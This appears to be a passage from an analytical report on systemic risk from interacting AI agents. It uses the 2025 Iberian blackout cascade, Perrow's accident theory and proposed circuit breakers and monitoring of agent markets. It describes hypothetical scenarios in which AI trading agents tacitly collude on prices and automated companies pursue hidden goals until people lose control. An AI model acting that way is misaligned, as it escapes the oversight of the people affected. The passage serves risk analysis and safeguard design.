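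"Inevitable" is a forecast, and Reid and colleagues' consultations suggest that few organisations deliberately connect their agents yet. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that the outcome depends on cost. The network will remain sparse if deploying agents stays expensive, but adoption could grow faster than the safeguards if deployment becomes almost free.

However, a supersystem can form without anyone deciding to connect its parts. Spanish households bought rooftop solar panels for their own reasons, and each system had a device that disconnected it when the local voltage got too high. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, neither the national grid operator nor the local networks could monitor or control most of these small systems. By April 2025 there were enough of them for their combined disconnections to affect the whole grid. AI agents that follow the same price or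 write to the same database could become linked in the same way.

### The Iberian blackout

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage.

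The loop involved reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines supply it when they carry little power, so high voltage is more likely on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand.

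Shortly after noon, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings, partly by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The table combines times from the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with details from Power Magazine.

| Time | What happened |
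|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces start to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
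| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Plants disconnected to protect their equipment from the high voltage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnections raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Trading firms' safety pauses in 2010 and Amazon's health checks in 2025 also protected one part of a system while adding strain to the rest.

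The losses grew with each step, and the time between steps shrank from 19 seconds to about one. A loop gain above 1 would produce this pattern, but we can't measure the gain from it, because the pattern also depended on the plants' locations and settings.

Spain's rules made the loop stronger. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved the amount it absorbed, regardless of the voltage. Some owners had set their plants to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without a delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spain also let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts (kV) at times, while the usual European limit was 420 kV. Plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

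An invented example shows why a narrow margin is dangerous. Suppose ten plants are set to disconnect at voltages 1 kV apart, from 431 to 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. Nothing happens at 430 kV. At 431, the first plant disconnects and raises the voltage to 432.5, which disconnects the second, and so on until all ten are off and the voltage is 446. Only the first plant would disconnect if each disconnection raised the voltage by 0.9 kV instead, or if the settings were 2 kV apart. No plant's owner could work this out without knowing the other owners' settings.

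ENTSO-E also identified a feedback loop involving rooftop solar systems on homes. High voltage caused these systems to disconnect, so local networks drew more power from the main grid. This shifted power flows and left some transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

The blackout is strong evidence that machines belonging to many owners can form a fast reinforcing loop and do serious physical harm. The machines followed fixed rules, so it isn't evidence about AI. Spain also has a grid operator with some authority over the plants, though very little over the rooftop panels, so this wasn't a pure supersystem.

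### What interacting AI might add

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, studied what AI agents might add to such risks. They used earlier research and two constructed scenarios to sort the risks into categories. In the first scenario, set in an automated electricity grid, trading agents imitate one another and make prices swing, or keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In the second, about social welfare, agents end up with an implicit system for scoring citizens.

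They described their study as exploratory and as the first to cover AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents together. The claim to be first depends on that exact combination, because they acknowledged a large overlap with a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and co-authors. The scenarios help identify what to look for but don't measure how often such loops form or how strong they are.

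Many real loops have a gain below 1, and others may soon reach a limit. Critch's flash economy includes factories that each build five more a day until their resources run out. If each factory covered a square kilometre and lasted a day, the descendants of one factory would need all the land on Earth after about 12 days. Supplies of ore, energy and transport would therefore limit growth long before then. The Iberian loop was also limited by the number of plants left to disconnect, but the grid collapsed before the loop reached that limit.

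### Are serious accidents inevitable?

Perrow claimed that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have serious accidents. If he is right, such systems would keep producing dangerous interactions and some would get past the safeguards, which would support the second and fourth premises. He also argued that safety devices can make accidents more likely, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

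Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These "high-reliability organisations" have leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, staff with the training and authority to act on the spot, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

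In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had been no accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found several near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the signal for take-off instead. Pilots were moving nuclear-armed interceptors down the runway when an officer in a car signalled them to stop.

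In another example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. It had been watching a missile-warning radar station as a backup, so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a communications fault. If the bomber had crashed into the station, they would have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in a real attack.

Sagan concluded that this history supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school. He also found that organisations often learned little from near misses, because people wanted to avoid blame. The evidence can be read differently, since a person did stop the planes at Volk Field. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute because he predicted only that accidents will happen eventually. A system with a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year has a 74 per cent chance of going 30 years without one, so a clean record of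 that length is weak evidence for either side.

The blackout gives each view some support. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an article from the UK Energy Research Centre, called the conditions challenging but not unmanageable. Wind and solar plants can control voltage if the rules require it, and the Spanish grid operator had already noticed the gap in the rules and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. This fits the high-reliability view, since better practice could have prevented the collapse. But the article quoted the engineer Keith Bell's estimate that a major power outage happens somewhere in the world once or twice a year on average. Some outages may be practically certain even if each one is preventable.

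Perrow's claim is therefore easier to accept for accidents than for catastrophes. Decades of large blackouts show that power grids keep failing, but they don't show that one of the failures will eventually be global.

The high-reliability answer has a different weakness. All four of its habits belong to an organisation, but a supersystem has no leaders to put safety first, nobody to train all the staff and no shared record of near misses. Email has no owner either, but it stays reliable through limits in each program rather than through these habits.

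### Seeing a loop in time

The Iberian grid's operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and about 20 more before the next. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped, but staff had to connect them by hand, and only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and could not reconnect them in time.

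Other parts of the loop were invisible. Besides the rooftop panels, 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units quickly reduced their output or disconnected for reasons the experts could not establish. People could see the voltage on a screen, but they also needed time to respond. The third premise is therefore well supported for fast loops.

A slow loop gives people more time to respond, but they may not recognize it. Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of data. This would require monitoring agents across many owners, which Chan and colleagues have proposed.

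*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes the same difficulty as a problem of timing. The paper treats AI as a complex system, with feedback loops, cascades and rare but very damaging events. Its examples of loops include house price predictions that influence the prices they predict, and power cuts that disrupt the internet, which then causes more power cuts. Regulators can still do a lot early in such a process, but they know little about it then. By the time they understand it, it may be too late to act, as when a country closes its borders after a disease has spread widely.

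They therefore recommend that regulators act early, on a large enough scale, and adapt their rules as they learn. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because effects in complex systems are often hard to foresee. The paper brings together other people's research and comparisons with fields such as public health. It makes a good case that feedback loops in AI deserve attention, but it doesn't test whether its recommendations would prevent a failure.

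Acting early also means responding to many false alarms. Suppose one new loop in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. About 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. Regulators could respond to each alarm with a brief pause, but they would soon lose support if they shut systems down every time.

In the production web and gradual disempowerment scenarios, people notice the problem but don't act on it. Critch imagines board members and officials who worry about the automated companies, while countries with looser rules boom and others loosen theirs to keep up. But such races don't always lower standards. Critch cites policy research on cases where competition raised safety standards or left them at a middle level. So it is reasonable to expect that a slow loop will be hard to stop, but not to assume that people will fail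 to stop it.

### Brakes that held and brakes that didn't

According to Power Magazine, the automatic emergency plans in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. The plans mainly covered shortages of generation, which they handle by disconnecting customers to reduce demand. But this time the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. More rotating machinery, which helps a grid resist sudden changes in frequency, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

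Circuit breakers therefore have to measure the right thing. A breaker that monitors how fast agents spend money, for example, might miss a loop that fills a shared database with false information. The investigators recommended controlling the shunt reactors automatically and having power plants respond directly to voltage, both of which are already technically possible. They also adapted two recommendations from their inquiry into a similar blackout in south-east Europe in 2024, which Europe's grid operators had not learned from quickly enough to prevent this one.

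Another brake, separation, did work. When the lines to France disconnected, the disturbance stopped there, and the rest of Europe had no significant trouble. Nobody had to identify the cause of the failure first. The five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash was probably another such brake. Since some loops do have working brakes, an argument that a loop could cause a catastrophe must include a reason why the brakes would fail in the worst case.

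Tomašev and colleagues propose several safeguards for markets in which agents trade with each other. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, would trigger a response, which could range from higher fees for the agents involved to a pause in all non-essential activity. The market would also be separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would check important actions before they took effect.

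They suggest that a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe the messages between agents, while a single model's reasoning is opaque. This is an advantage if somebody owns the marketplace, but an owned marketplace doesn't meet the first premise, and they don't explain how to bring in agents that already trade elsewhere. They also acknowledge that agents with thorough safety checks might be slower and more expensive, so customers could prefer less careful ones. A very capable system might also produce more requests than people could check.

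Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent brake. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but says researchers still have to work out that level for each industry.

### Global harm that nobody can undo

The last premise has the least evidence. Every loop described in this report eventually stopped, and people repaired most of the damage. Portugal restored its grid by 12:22 a.m. on 29 April, and Spain restored its transmission system by about 4 a.m.

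Engineers tried to restart the grid with power stations that can start without outside electricity, and with power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart it with these stations failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone links with some local networks and power stations had also failed. The recovery was quick partly because most of the surrounding world was still working, and if a loop stopped systems everywhere at once, there would be no working neighbours to help.

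A global failure wouldn't necessarily be permanent, because people would still have their tools and skills. The world's large grids are mostly separate, so a voltage collapse can't spread between continents the way one spread across Spain. Software has fewer natural boundaries. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 spread from North America to other regions within hours, but engineers fixed it within a day.

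Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason why harm could be permanent. In the past, even very harsh governments and economies were limited by their need for people's work and cooperation. If AI can replace workers, officials and soldiers, people lose that leverage and the means to reverse the change. The historical part of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion is a prediction about a world that doesn't exist yet, so no past case can confirm it.

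A common objection is that people would still own the automated companies. If each company's software did what its shareholders wanted, the profits would go to people even if none of them worked. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on investments or government payments, which they call relative disempowerment. For that to become a disaster, owners must also lose control of their companies, or a few owners must abandon everyone else. Critch's story includes the first possibility, since each company's real goals are hidden in a large network of numbers that developers tuned for productivity. So besides a feedback loop, the worst outcomes require AI systems that don't reliably do what people want, or people who use them against others.

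Kulveit and colleagues disagree that this weakens their case. They argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough, because companies and states would still face pressure to replace people. Watching labour's share of national income would test part of their argument. Their prediction would look stronger if that share fell steadily while the economy grew and governments became less responsive to voters, and weaker if it stayed near 60 per cent as companies adopted AI widely.

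Permanent harm doesn't always require such a long chain of events. How much damage a loop can do depends mostly on what it controls. The booksellers' runaway price hurt nobody, but in Critch's flash war, one false signal is enough to start a war because the systems control nuclear weapons. In one version, people stand between the detection systems and the weapons, but the war still happens because they have orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A person in the loop can stop it only if they have the time and authority to doubt the signal, as the officer at Volk Field did.
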